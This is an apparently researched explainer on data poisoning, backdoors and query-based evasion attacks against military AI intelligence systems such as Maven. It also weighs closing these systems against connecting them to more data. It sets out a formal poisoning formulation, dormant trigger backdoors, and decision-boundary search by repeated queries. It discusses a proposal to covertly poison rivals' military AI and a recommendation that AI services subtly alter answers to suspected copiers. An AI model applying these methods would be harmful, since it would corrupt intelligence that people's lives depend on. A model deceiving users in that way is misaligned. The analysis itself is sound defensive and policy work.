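# Data poisoning and the security of external interfaces to military AI intelligence systems

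## How outside data reaches a military AI intelligence system

A military AI intelligence system is software that uses machine learning to turn sensor data and reports into detections, assessments or proposed targets for military staff. To train a system to recognise missile launchers, for example, engineers collect many pictures in which people have marked the launchers, and a training program adjusts a statistical model until its answers match the marks. The system's output depends on those examples and on the images, messages and documents it processes every day. Much of this material comes from outside the organisation that runs the system.

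Any channel that carries outside data into the system is an external interface, and so is any channel through which outsiders supply models, software or maintenance, or query the system. An adversary may be able to use the same channels. The danger that has drawn the most attention is data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from or the stored material it later retrieves. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues that a poisoner can succeed by manipulating what the model learns from, without breaking into the code or the network. If that is right, it matters greatly for how far armed forces should open these systems to suppliers, allies, humanitarian organisations and independent examiners, a question on which informed people disagree.

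### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this kind is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a platform that analysts and commanders use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply computer vision, the automatic recognition of objects in images, to drone footage that it had too few analysts to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced Google and built the platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

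Maven has also spread quickly. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates roughly 80,000 a year later, though the estimate relies on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that an October 2026 licence lets every Marine command open accounts on any applicable network. The previous licence covered only selected units on the military's Secret-level network. NATO's own version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with accreditation for classified networks, according to the defence publisher Janes.

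At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. The data sources include drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals and written reports. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) also lists social media and data brokers, which compile and sell records on people. Terrill writes that officials put the text alone at about six million pages a day.

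The system uses this data to generate several products. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in a live video feed with yellow boxes. When the user selects a target, the software ranks nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes target lists that commanders can sort by type and rank by importance, and that the system rebuilds within minutes of receiving damage reports. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast bodies of text to answer questions in ordinary language, are added to these components. Anthropic's Claude was the first to be used this way, but a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its vendors to remove it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* treats Claude as an add-on that made the other components easier to operate, since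 the data fusion and damage assessment predate it.

Defense One describes a fixed order in which people act on these products. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Pentagon policy requires that humans select every target, but it is less clear how much work that selection involves. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, citing Palantir representatives, that parts of the platform can run automatically up to the point where one operator approves a target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In trials, soldiers sent their approvals by phone or tablet.

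### From a satellite image to the analyst's screen and back

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked in a yard full of lorries. Public accounts describe each later stage separately, so the sequence below is a reconstruction.

An object of interest such as the launcher typically takes up about 0.02 percent of the field of view, and its owners are usually trying to hide it. The figure comes from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who gave it in an interview with The Cipher Brief while he was director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government.

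At ingestion, software converts the image to a common format, cleans it and files it. Many sensors use their own formats, which makes conversion harder. Ingestion is also a natural point to attach provenance, a checkable record of where an item came from and what was done to it. Hershkovitz points out that normalising data and removing duplicates can strip away small irregularities that would have revealed tampering.

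To turn the image into a training example, a person then outlines the launcher and names it. NGA buys much of this labour. In July 2024 it awarded the San Francisco company Scale AI a one-year contract to label data for NGA's part of Maven, according to the agency's *Contract Announcements*. A far larger labelling contract, Sequoia, went to the startup Enabled Intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. NGA meant Sequoia to support Maven's computer-vision algorithms, among other programmes. The agency's own analysts contribute too. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, its public account of its AI work, lists among its aims improving how analysts' structured observations are converted into labels.

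The labelled image goes into the training set, and engineers test the resulting model on images they held back. After that, the model produces detections from new images without a labeller. NGA had stored a billion detections by mid-2025, according to the news outlet Hvylya.

Next, the system overlays the detection on other sources, such as a radar return, an intercepted call or a field report. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he wants several sources to overlap before he calls an identification positive. This protects against a false item in any one source if the sources are independent, but two reports based on the same social media post count as only one source.

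When an analyst asks a question, such as what has moved at a particular yard in the past month, the software retrieves stored detections and documents and gives them to a language model to use as the basis for its answer. CSIS reports that one Maven tool does this with documents that users upload. Palantir has also demonstrated detections from another company's AI system flowing into Maven, where language-model assistants could query them.

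Finally, a yellow box or a paragraph of text appears on the analyst's screen, and the analyst accepts, corrects or rejects it. Some products go out without this review. Breaking Defense reports that NGA marks them with a template stating that no human has touched them.

The system's outputs can also return to it as training data. NGA wants more analyst feedback to reach its models, so that corrections can improve the next version. MeriTalk (2025) quotes Whitworth as telling a conference that the agency had started to train industry models on its own reporting. But a wrong detection that a hurried analyst approves can enter the next training round as a correct example, and a report based on a false document can teach a later model the same falsehood. The feedback loop thus connects the last stage to the first in a pipeline that Hershkovitz describes as a sequence of trust dependencies, in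 which each stage trusts the output of the one before it.

### Who can write, who can read

Three kinds of access matter for security. Write access lets someone put data into the system, read access lets them see what it holds, and query access lets them submit inputs and see the answers. The permissions in individual contracts are mostly not public, so the table shows what each channel inherently allows.

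| Interface | Who can write through it | Who outside can read through it |
|---|---|---|
| Military sensors | The unit that runs the sensor; indirectly, an adversary who arranges what the sensor records | Nobody, unless the data link leaks |
| Commercial imagery and other feeds | The company that sells the feed | The company learns which places its customer asks about |
| Open-source collection | Anyone who can publish or post | Nobody |
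| Bought datasets and labels | The broker, the labelling firm, and the people from whom they collected | Labellers see the images they label |
| Pre-trained models | The developer, and anyone whose material the developer trained on | Nobody, unless the developer also runs the model |
| Supplier maintenance | Software and algorithm companies, through updates | The same companies, as far as their engineers need data or logs |
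| Allied networks | Allied staff and sensors | Allies, for products cleared for release |
| Reporting channels for civilians and humanitarian bodies | Whoever files a report | At most a confirmation of receipt |
| Query access | Users who can also upload documents or correct labels | Users, within their role and clearance |

In several of these rows, an outsider needs no account to get data into the system. Someone who posts a false sighting on social media has a weak form of write access, without a password or any contact with the military. So does a crew that parks a wooden decoy launcher in a field. Neither can tell whether the item entered the system or how much weight it carried.

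Suppliers are at the other extreme, because they can change what the system does, which is a stronger power than adding one more picture to its data. Many firms have this power. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, counts at least 21 software and AI companies that took part, and interviewees thought the number might be as high as 70. An integrator, ECS Federal, brought companies in, replaced them and updated their products in a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback. According to Hvylya, the code can now change within a day. Fast updates are useful when conditions change. For example, Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it.

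Outside data can reach a system through a pre-trained model. The buyer usually starts with a general model that someone else has trained on outside data, then fine-tunes it by training it a little further on the buyer's own data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, identifies three situations that expose the buyer: training from scratch on outside data, fine-tuning a downloaded model, and handing the entire training job to a third party. The public record shows that Maven uses outside data and outside models. It is not known whether any of its suppliers trains models entirely out of the government's sight.

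Data flows both ways between the United States and its allies. Maven can restrict data and even screen layout by role and clearance, and Probasco credits this feature with helping NATO members join an exercise in 2023. CSIS reports that another function processes disclosure requests and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. An American error can thus become an ally's input, and the ally's reply may later look like independent confirmation.

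Humanitarian organizations have the most limited channel. Hospitals and aid groups report their coordinates so that they will be put on a no-strike list. CSIS quotes a non-exhaustive list of six baseline capabilities from Palantir's documentation. None of the six covers receiving these reports, so they presumably reach Maven only if staff enter them by hand.

An attacker who can query the system and see its answers can refine a deception by trial and error, even though the queries do not change the system. Central Command alone has 13,000 accounts, about 2,500 of them in regular use, according to Hvylya. Cinà and colleagues note that most poisoning attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect have not relied on queries. Instead, the attacker trains a surrogate model that approximates the target, develops the poison on it and hopes the poison also works on the target. Withholding query access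 therefore slows an attacker but does not rule out poisoning.

### Poisoning, manipulation, intrusion and error

The launcher in the yard could appear on the analyst's screen as an ordinary lorry for four quite different reasons. In public discussion, people tend to treat them as the same.

An AI intelligence system may record a launcher as a lorry for several reasons. In data poisoning, someone may have added mislabelled pictures of launchers to the training data months earlier, making the model itself faulty. In input manipulation, the model is sound but receives deceptive input during operation, for example because the crew has used a canvas frame to give the launcher the outline of a lorry. Input manipulation also includes prompt injection, in which a language model follows hidden text in its source material as if it were an instruction. In direct intrusion, someone breaks into the network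 and changes the database entry. The error can also occur without an attacker, for example because the model performs poorly in snow. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent of the time in snow.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) draws much the same distinctions. It assigns poisoning to the training stage and "evasion", which means altering inputs to a finished model, to the deployment stage. It leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to conventional cybersecurity and excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Stored documents are harder to classify, because a false report planted in a database can mislead a language model that never trained on it. Hershkovitz counts the corruption of such repositories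 as poisoning. This wider usage makes sense, since the false report stays in place and affects the answer to every later query that retrieves it.

The categories can also combine. An intruder may use stolen access to poison a training set, and an honest labeling mistake does the same damage as a malicious one. Each problem still needs its own remedy. Retraining on clean data fixes poisoning but doesn't stop canvas-frame decoys from fooling the system. Stronger passwords would not have corrected the outdated record that, according to preliminary findings, led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

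### The formal definition of poisoning

Let $D$ be the clean training set, made up of pairs $(x, y)$ in which $x$ is an image and $y$ its label. The attacker contributes a set $D_p$ of $m$ poisoned pairs, normally few beside the size of $D$, and the engineers unknowingly train on

$$D' = D \cup D_p$$

In the notation of Cinà and colleagues, an attacker who can alter existing items as well as add new ones replaces some $x$ by $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ must come from a set of admissible changes (for instance, changes too slight for a labeller to notice). The learning algorithm still works as designed but, as *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes, it minimises its loss, a measure of how far the model's answers lie from the labels, over the original and poisoned data together, $D \cup D_p$, instead of over $D$ alone.

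The attacker chooses $D_p$ with the result of that training in view, which makes the choice a problem on two levels:

$$\max_{D_p}\; G(\theta') \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \ell(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

In the inner problem, the victim finds the parameters $\theta'$ that minimise the loss $\ell$ on the poisoned set. In the outer problem, the attacker seeks the $D_p$ that makes the trained model score highest on the attacker's goal $G$. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey by Pinlong Zhao and colleagues, describes the usual approach as alternating between training the model and adjusting the poison based on the result. An outsider cannot do this on the victim's model, which is why surrogates matter so much.

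The attacker's choice of $G$ determines the type of poisoning. If $G$ is the model's error on all clean images, the attacker aims to degrade the model's overall performance, for example by making a vehicle detector so unreliable that analysts switch it off. NIST classes this as an availability attack.

In a targeted error, $G$ rewards only one chosen mistake. For example, the model labels one particular air-defence radar as a water tank but labels every other object correctly.

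A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, a model might reliably recognise tanks except those with a certain pattern painted on the turret. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both some of the training data and the input in operation.

Ordinary testing exposes some of these types much more easily than others. General degradation shows up as poor accuracy on held-back images, as long as those images are clean. A targeted error or a backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged, and Hershkovitz warns that a model may gain full operational certification with the manipulation still inside it.

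Attackers in war also have an advantage that those in civilian settings often lack. Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance which items the model is supposed to get wrong. An army can meet this condition because it knows exactly what its own launchers look like and decides what to paint on them. Getting the poisoned data $D_p$ into the training set $D$ is harder.

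## The case for keeping the systems closed

Armed forces have four security reasons for giving outsiders little or no access to these systems. Every interface gives attackers another way to enter, shared outputs can expose sources and blind spots, an enemy who can query a system can learn how to fool it, and planted data may have no effect until a crisis. A fifth reason is accountability, since outside scrutiny exposes armed forces to legal and political trouble. The officials who come closest to this position in public have mostly warned about one danger at a time and have not asked for full closure, so the whole case has to be assembled from their separate warnings.

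### More ways in, and more to see

In a 2021 speech, Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber operations, complained that people treated a finished algorithm as if nobody would attack it. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted her as saying that if an adversary can inject uncertainty into any part of the process, "we're kind of dead in the water". According to Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, she also said that an officer back from a fellowship at MIT had asked her which organisation defended the service's algorithms, and that she had to tell the officer there wasn't one.

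Each new partner also brings its own staff, software and suppliers, and an attacker needs a weakness in only one of them. Edacheril Mathew, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, said in 2026 that roughly 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the network for top-secret material. According to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*, he worried that one AI system's actions could affect every connected network. He asked for clear limits on what such systems may do, a much milder remedy than disconnecting them.

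A Georgetown University paper quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine found that engineers often cannot patch machine-learning flaws as they would flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can replace a faulty line of code, but the effects of poisoned data are spread through a trained model's parameters. This makes it more important to prevent poisoning. However, Edward Vasko, a cybersecurity director at Boise State University, told a conference that the biggest attack surface was the volume of data the military collects, more than any access point. If he is right, collecting less data would help more than cutting off partners, but few intelligence services would choose to collect less.

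Another security reason for keeping the systems closed is to stop information about them from reaching adversaries. In December 2018 the Pentagon's acting chief management officer exempted Project Maven's technical and programme information from public disclosure. Hershman (2018) argued in *Determination of the Chief Management Officer* that such information, "individually or in the aggregate", would help an adversary identify capabilities and vulnerabilities. The information she listed includes training data, labelling procedures, performance metrics and "relative weaknesses".

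Harmless items can reveal secrets when combined. For example, the United States might send an ally a daily list of the lorries detected in one yard, with times. The lorries are not secret, but after a few weeks the times may show when a satellite passes, the empty days may show which weather obscures its view, and the smallest vehicle listed gives a rough idea of how much detail it captures. Performance figures are more directly useful. An enemy who has read that Maven's algorithms recognised tanks half as often in snow knows to move tanks in snow. The weakness of Hershman's reasoning is that it could justify withholding almost anything, since almost any fact might be the one somebody is missing.

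### What an enemy learns by asking

An image classifier in effect divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each answer. The decision boundary is where the answer changes, for example from "launcher" to "lorry". An attacker can find this boundary without seeing the classifier's code.

Take a photograph $x$ of a launcher, with the correct label $y$, and one kind of change, such as adding canvas. With no canvas the model answers "launcher", and with full cover it answers "lorry". The attacker tries half cover. If the answer is still "launcher", the change of answer lies somewhere between half and full cover, and the attacker tries three quarters. Provided the answer flips only once along the way, each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the flip to about one part in a thousand. In symbols, the attacker measures

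$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\alpha > 0 : f\!\left(x + \alpha\,\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\right) \neq y\right\}$$

where $f$ is the model's answer, $\theta$ the direction of change and $\alpha$ its size. According to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), most attacks of this kind then vary $\theta$ repeatedly, looking for directions in which the boundary is closer. What the attacker wants is a very small change that still turns the launcher into a lorry.

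*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the first attack that needs only a model's final decisions and is effective against general models and complex natural images. On standard vision tasks, its changes to the images were about as small as those made by attackers who could compute directly how the model responds to each pixel. Keeping the code secret is therefore weak protection if the enemy can query the model. Hiding the model's confidence scores is not enough either, since *Out-of-the-box* (2025) describes attacks on object detectors that need only the class labels. A defender can still limit the number of queries. A successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of them, according to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), which proposes a defence based on tracking queries. At ten queries a day, a thousand would take more than three months.

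Changing pixels in an image is much easier than changing a physical vehicle. *ColorFD* (2026), which develops a query-based attack on detectors in overhead imagery, still treats physical feasibility as a primary challenge for the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022) found many attacks meant to hide objects infeasible, partly because the attacker would have to know so much about the target system. Supporters of closure can fairly cite this as evidence that secrecy works, but it is also evidence that the laboratory literature overstates the danger.

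Armies try to fool computer vision even when they cannot test their ideas on the real target. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's chief technology officer, confirmed that Russian crews laid tyres on bombers for this purpose. In 2026 Russian vehicles appeared in vivid stripes meant to confuse AI-assisted Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a vehicle look unlike the images in the training set. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until engineers retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles.

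A crew without query access has to drive under the drones to find out whether its stripes work. If the crew could query the system, it could photograph twenty patterns, submit the pictures and have a replacement ready when the first pattern fails. This takes no mathematics, and for crews planning camouflage it is probably a more practical use of queries than searching for the smallest change to an image that would fool the system.

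An outsider can also copy a model by querying it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers, which can mean querying the original millions of times, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) explains. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. A military attacker could use a copy as a surrogate and test attacks on it privately, without limit. *ColorFD* notes that the success of attacks prepared on a surrogate depends strongly on its similarity to the target.

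The comparison with military systems is limited, because these companies sell access to the public, whereas a classified system has a known list of users. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also acknowledged that the copies lack the originals' full capability, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But one of the commercial defences is poorly suited to war. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* lists, among the agencies' recommendations, subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. If a targeting system did that to a wrongly suspected ally, the ally would be acting on false intelligence, so refusing the query is safer.

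### Poison that waits

The remaining security reason is that, as Hershkovitz warns, an adversary can plant a manipulation years before it is needed and leave it inactive until a crisis or a chosen trigger activates it. A good peacetime record is therefore weak evidence that a system is clean. In 2024 Jennifer Swanson, the Army's software acquisition chief, said "I don't think our data is poisoned now", which is very hard to check if the poison is dormant. She added that a war against a near-equal opponent would require the Army to know exactly where the threats lay.

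Supporters of closure argue that militaries should refuse doubtful data before training a model on it. A new data feed brings benefits at once, but the damage may come on the first day of a war, when nobody has time to retrain the model. Disconnecting the feed then would not remove what the model had already learned from it.

It is uncertain how likely this is. Hershkovitz presents four representative poisoning cases, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot and a study of a model for dosing the drug warfarin. None involved a military system or a manipulation that stayed dormant until a crisis. Dormant poisoning would leave few traces before it was used, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

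### Scrutiny as a cost

Outside access can also produce evidence against the organisation that grants it. A log of what the screen showed before a strike could interest a court, a legislature or a newspaper. Google left Maven after its employees protested, which showed that publicity could drive away a supplier.

The Pentagon has defended its secrecy on security grounds. The Intercept (2019) asked for documents on Google's part in Maven, and the department found 5,000 relevant pages and withheld them all. *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports a federal judge's ruling that year that the department had not adequately explained how the request fell under the critical infrastructure exemption it had claimed. The judge did not order the pages released. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in 2021 that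 the Pentagon had asked every year since 2015 for a new FOIA exemption covering unclassified tactics and similar records, and that Congress had refused each time.

Hershman wrote that she had weighed the public interest and found the risk of harm greater. Her determination does not cite embarrassment or liability as a motive, and it would be unfair to assume one. But an enemy could use a record such as the system's error rate to decide when to move, and a legislator could use it to judge whether the system is fit for use. Security can justify withholding that figure from the public. It is a weaker reason for withholding it from a judge or a cleared examiner who would read it in private, and secrecy at that point mainly protects the institution.

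### A proposal to poison rivals first

Some of the clearest support for the closure camp's fears comes from an American proposal to use data poisoning against rivals. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of rivals' military AI, in peacetime if necessary. He would do this under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress for covert action. Part of the aim is to make rivals distrust their targeting software, which may lead them to fall back on slower human methods even if the poisoned data does little damage.

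Conti expects rivals to use the same kind of attack against the United States. He writes that they are actively developing such attacks, and that the country is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. His views are not Pentagon policy, but if an American military lawyer thinks the method lawful and cheap, planners in Beijing or Moscow may think so too. His article also shows a gap in the case for closure. He rates a compromised engineer inside the rival's own programme as the delivery method most likely to succeed, though also the riskiest, and closing external interfaces would not stop that engineer.

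Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, cites Conti and gives reasons for restraint in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). White argues that poisoned data can spread harm more widely than poisoned petrol, which affects little beyond the armoured vehicle that burns it. Military and civilian users share and reuse the same datasets, so the damage can reach humanitarian systems or civilian infrastructure. The poisoned data may also be impossible to remove from trained models. He adds that the law of armed conflict mostly applies once a conflict exists, while poisoners act earlier. He looks to the Martens Clause to fill that gap, since under it humanitarian principles still protect people in situations that treaties do not cover, though he concedes that it provides no precise rules.

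Conti anticipated part of this problem and would choose datasets tied to military targets and design triggers that work only in clearly military situations. That answer is reasonable for backdoors, since a hospital's software is unlikely to meet the trigger. It does not cover the gradual distortions he also recommends, which need no trigger and would affect anyone who trained on the data. White offers no documented case of poison spreading in this way. But if he is right about how datasets circulate, data poisoned by the United States could end up in American models, given the dependence on outside data that Conti describes.

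### What isolation leaves open

The main objection to closure is that a system on an isolated network still runs on data and models made elsewhere. Hershkovitz argues that an attacker can poison even a classified model without breaking in, because corrupting a widely reused public dataset can be enough. A data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, can keep secrets from leaving the network, but it doesn't block a poisoned model, which enters in the permitted direction.

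Swanson said that every commercial language model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* (2024). Her remedy was to train a language model on verified military data inside a firewalled environment. She worried more about the algorithms that soldiers would use for battlefield decisions. Carried through, her approach would have the armed forces collect images with their own sensors, cleared staff label them, and government engineers train the model from scratch.

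Keeping the systems closed would shut out many of the people who can now write to them from a distance. It would not stop decoys, because a military satellite would photograph a wooden launcher just as a commercial satellite would. It also suits some components better than others. Armed forces own large stores of drone video that they can use to train a vehicle detector, but a general language model needs far more text than they are likely to have verified. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the Pentagon now offers commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform. Their developers train them partly on public data. A firewall around one of these models protects the questions that officers ask it, but cannot undo any poisoning that happened during training.

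Keeping the systems closed would take a lot of money and work. NGA's Sequoia contract for labelling alone is worth $708 million, and cleared analysts who took over that work would have less time for analysis. The force would also need thousands of new pictures from its own sensors for each new paint scheme. When Swanson proposed the method, she said that the Army did not fully know how to build a secure pipeline for machine learning, and that about a hundred companies had been unable to tell her. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a trade-off in which more data makes these systems both more useful and more exposed. Closing them also removes some protection, since a force that refuses commercial imagery loses an independent check on its own satellites.

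## The case for connecting the systems to more data and more suppliers

Connecting a system to more sources lets analysts check one source against another. An analyst with a single satellite image of a yard has nothing to compare it with. A commercial image, a radar pass and an ally's report would each provide a check. For example, a canvas frame that makes a launcher look like a lorry may do little to change its radar return. More feeds can therefore make a system harder to deceive, which is the best answer to the objection that every feed gives an attacker another way in.

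Suppose, for illustration, that each source misidentifies a vehicle one time in ten, the errors are independent, and the analyst follows the majority. With three sources, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If an enemy controls one of the three and always makes it wrong, the majority is wrong whenever either honest source errs, which is 19 percent of the time. An enemy who controlled the only source could mislead the analyst every time. With five sources, one of them controlled by the enemy, the majority is wrong about 5 percent of the time. Adding sources gives the enemy more chances to capture one, but an enemy would need to control three of the five to be sure of misleading the analyst.

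This arithmetic holds only where people or software weigh the sources separately. If engineers combine all five feeds into one training set, the model learns from the poisoned feed too, and the other four do not override it. Adding sources to an assessment is therefore much easier to justify than adding them to training data.

Extra feeds also keep records current, and a current record might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Often the missing data already exists in the Pentagon. In an October 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that outdated classification procedures trap vital data in "stovepipes", separate systems that do not share. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days* reports that he told the Air Force to test AI tools that help classify documents. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington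 think tank, said such tools could help coalitions, because over-classified information may never reach the partners who need it. He also warned that they could misclassify documents faster than people do.

Allies who cannot exchange data fight with different pictures of the same battlefield. One ally's radar may already have found a launcher, but that does not help if the detection cannot be sent to the force with a weapon in range. NATO has accepted this reasoning enough to run its own version of Maven. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre of expertise on air power, has sent all NATO commands and member nations a handbook on adopting AI, to help commanders who are not engineers decide what to deploy.

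### What the January 2026 strategy orders

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered wider data sharing within the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, on 9 January 2026. His orders appear in the Artificial Intelligence Strategy of the Department of War (2026), also called the AI Acceleration Strategy. He gave the armed services and other components 30 days to submit catalogues of their system interfaces, data and means of access, at every classification level, to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's AI programmes. The CDAO may direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who refuses one of its data requests has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering.

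Hegseth also wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Programme managers must buy modular designs, documented well enough for another company to connect its component without the main contractor's help. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in statute. Hegseth wants to remove "blockers", including delays in testing, data sharing and authorisations to operate (the security approvals a system needs before it goes onto a network).

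Most of the data provisions give read access to people who already hold clearances, without allowing outsiders to add anything. The model provisions matter more for poisoning because they speed up suppliers' updates, and thirty days is very little time to look for a backdoor. The catalogues are also a risk because they list every interface and how to reach it. Hershman worried about scattered details that an adversary could combine, and a catalogue would provide them already combined.

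Officials were still pushing for wider access to data in October 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, as saying that leadership expects that "you're going to expose your data". His office's data programmes cover 800 sources and reach about three million users.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

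The most visible product of this policy is GenAI.mil, a web platform that gives military staff, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed on 31 August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. GenAI.mil is mostly for office work and does not find targets, but the Pentagon plans to put the same class of model on its secret and top-secret networks.

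According to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. He said some 80,000 people used generative AI before the second Trump administration, on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. A day later Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, spoke of up to two million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. That is more than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform, so the lower figure is safer to use.

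Neither figure measures how good the models are, and some of the use results from pressure on staff. DefenseScoop reports that on launch day staff saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and that people in one Army office wondered whether their computers had been hacked. Another official told a reporter that he turns staff away if they bring him work they have not run through AI at least once.

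DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 to put commercial AI on classified networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their products are to run at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to secret, and at the more restricted Impact Level 7. The stated purposes include combining data and supporting commanders' decisions, but it was unclear how the department would use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

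The Pentagon left Anthropic out. Talks had broken down after the company insisted that the contract prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded that it allow all lawful uses. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal, and a second case was still before an appeals court in September.

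Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model because the lead among developers changes every month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. Michael has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument for several suppliers does not depend on which model is best.

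The episode also shows roughly how quickly the Pentagon can remove a model it has declared unsafe to rely on. Michael said Maven had changed over months earlier. Across all classified systems, about 90 percent of the work had moved by 10 September, roughly six months after the designation. A known backdoor is more urgent than a contract dispute, so an emergency order might go faster. But if removal could take about six months, Hegseth's demand for replaceable components looks like a security measure as well as a way to buy newer models.

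### Remove the barriers first, or check each link

Supporters of connection disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Hegseth places it on those who object to a connection, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Many security agencies instead expect whoever wants to connect to justify it, and they accept a new feed or supplier only after checking the link and the items that pass through it. The joint guidance on AI data security from American and allied agencies takes this approach.

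Suppose a company offers new images of the launcher's yard. Under Hegseth's approach, users would get the images quickly, and an officer who wanted to keep them out would have to explain why. A cautious agency would first establish who took the images and whether anyone had altered them, and might let analysts view them for months before engineers trained a model on them. The two approaches differ less than this example may suggest, because Hegseth's orders on data still defer to security guidelines and his board cannot waive a statute. Courtney's guide for programme managers, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, presents the demand for wartime speed alongside binding provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

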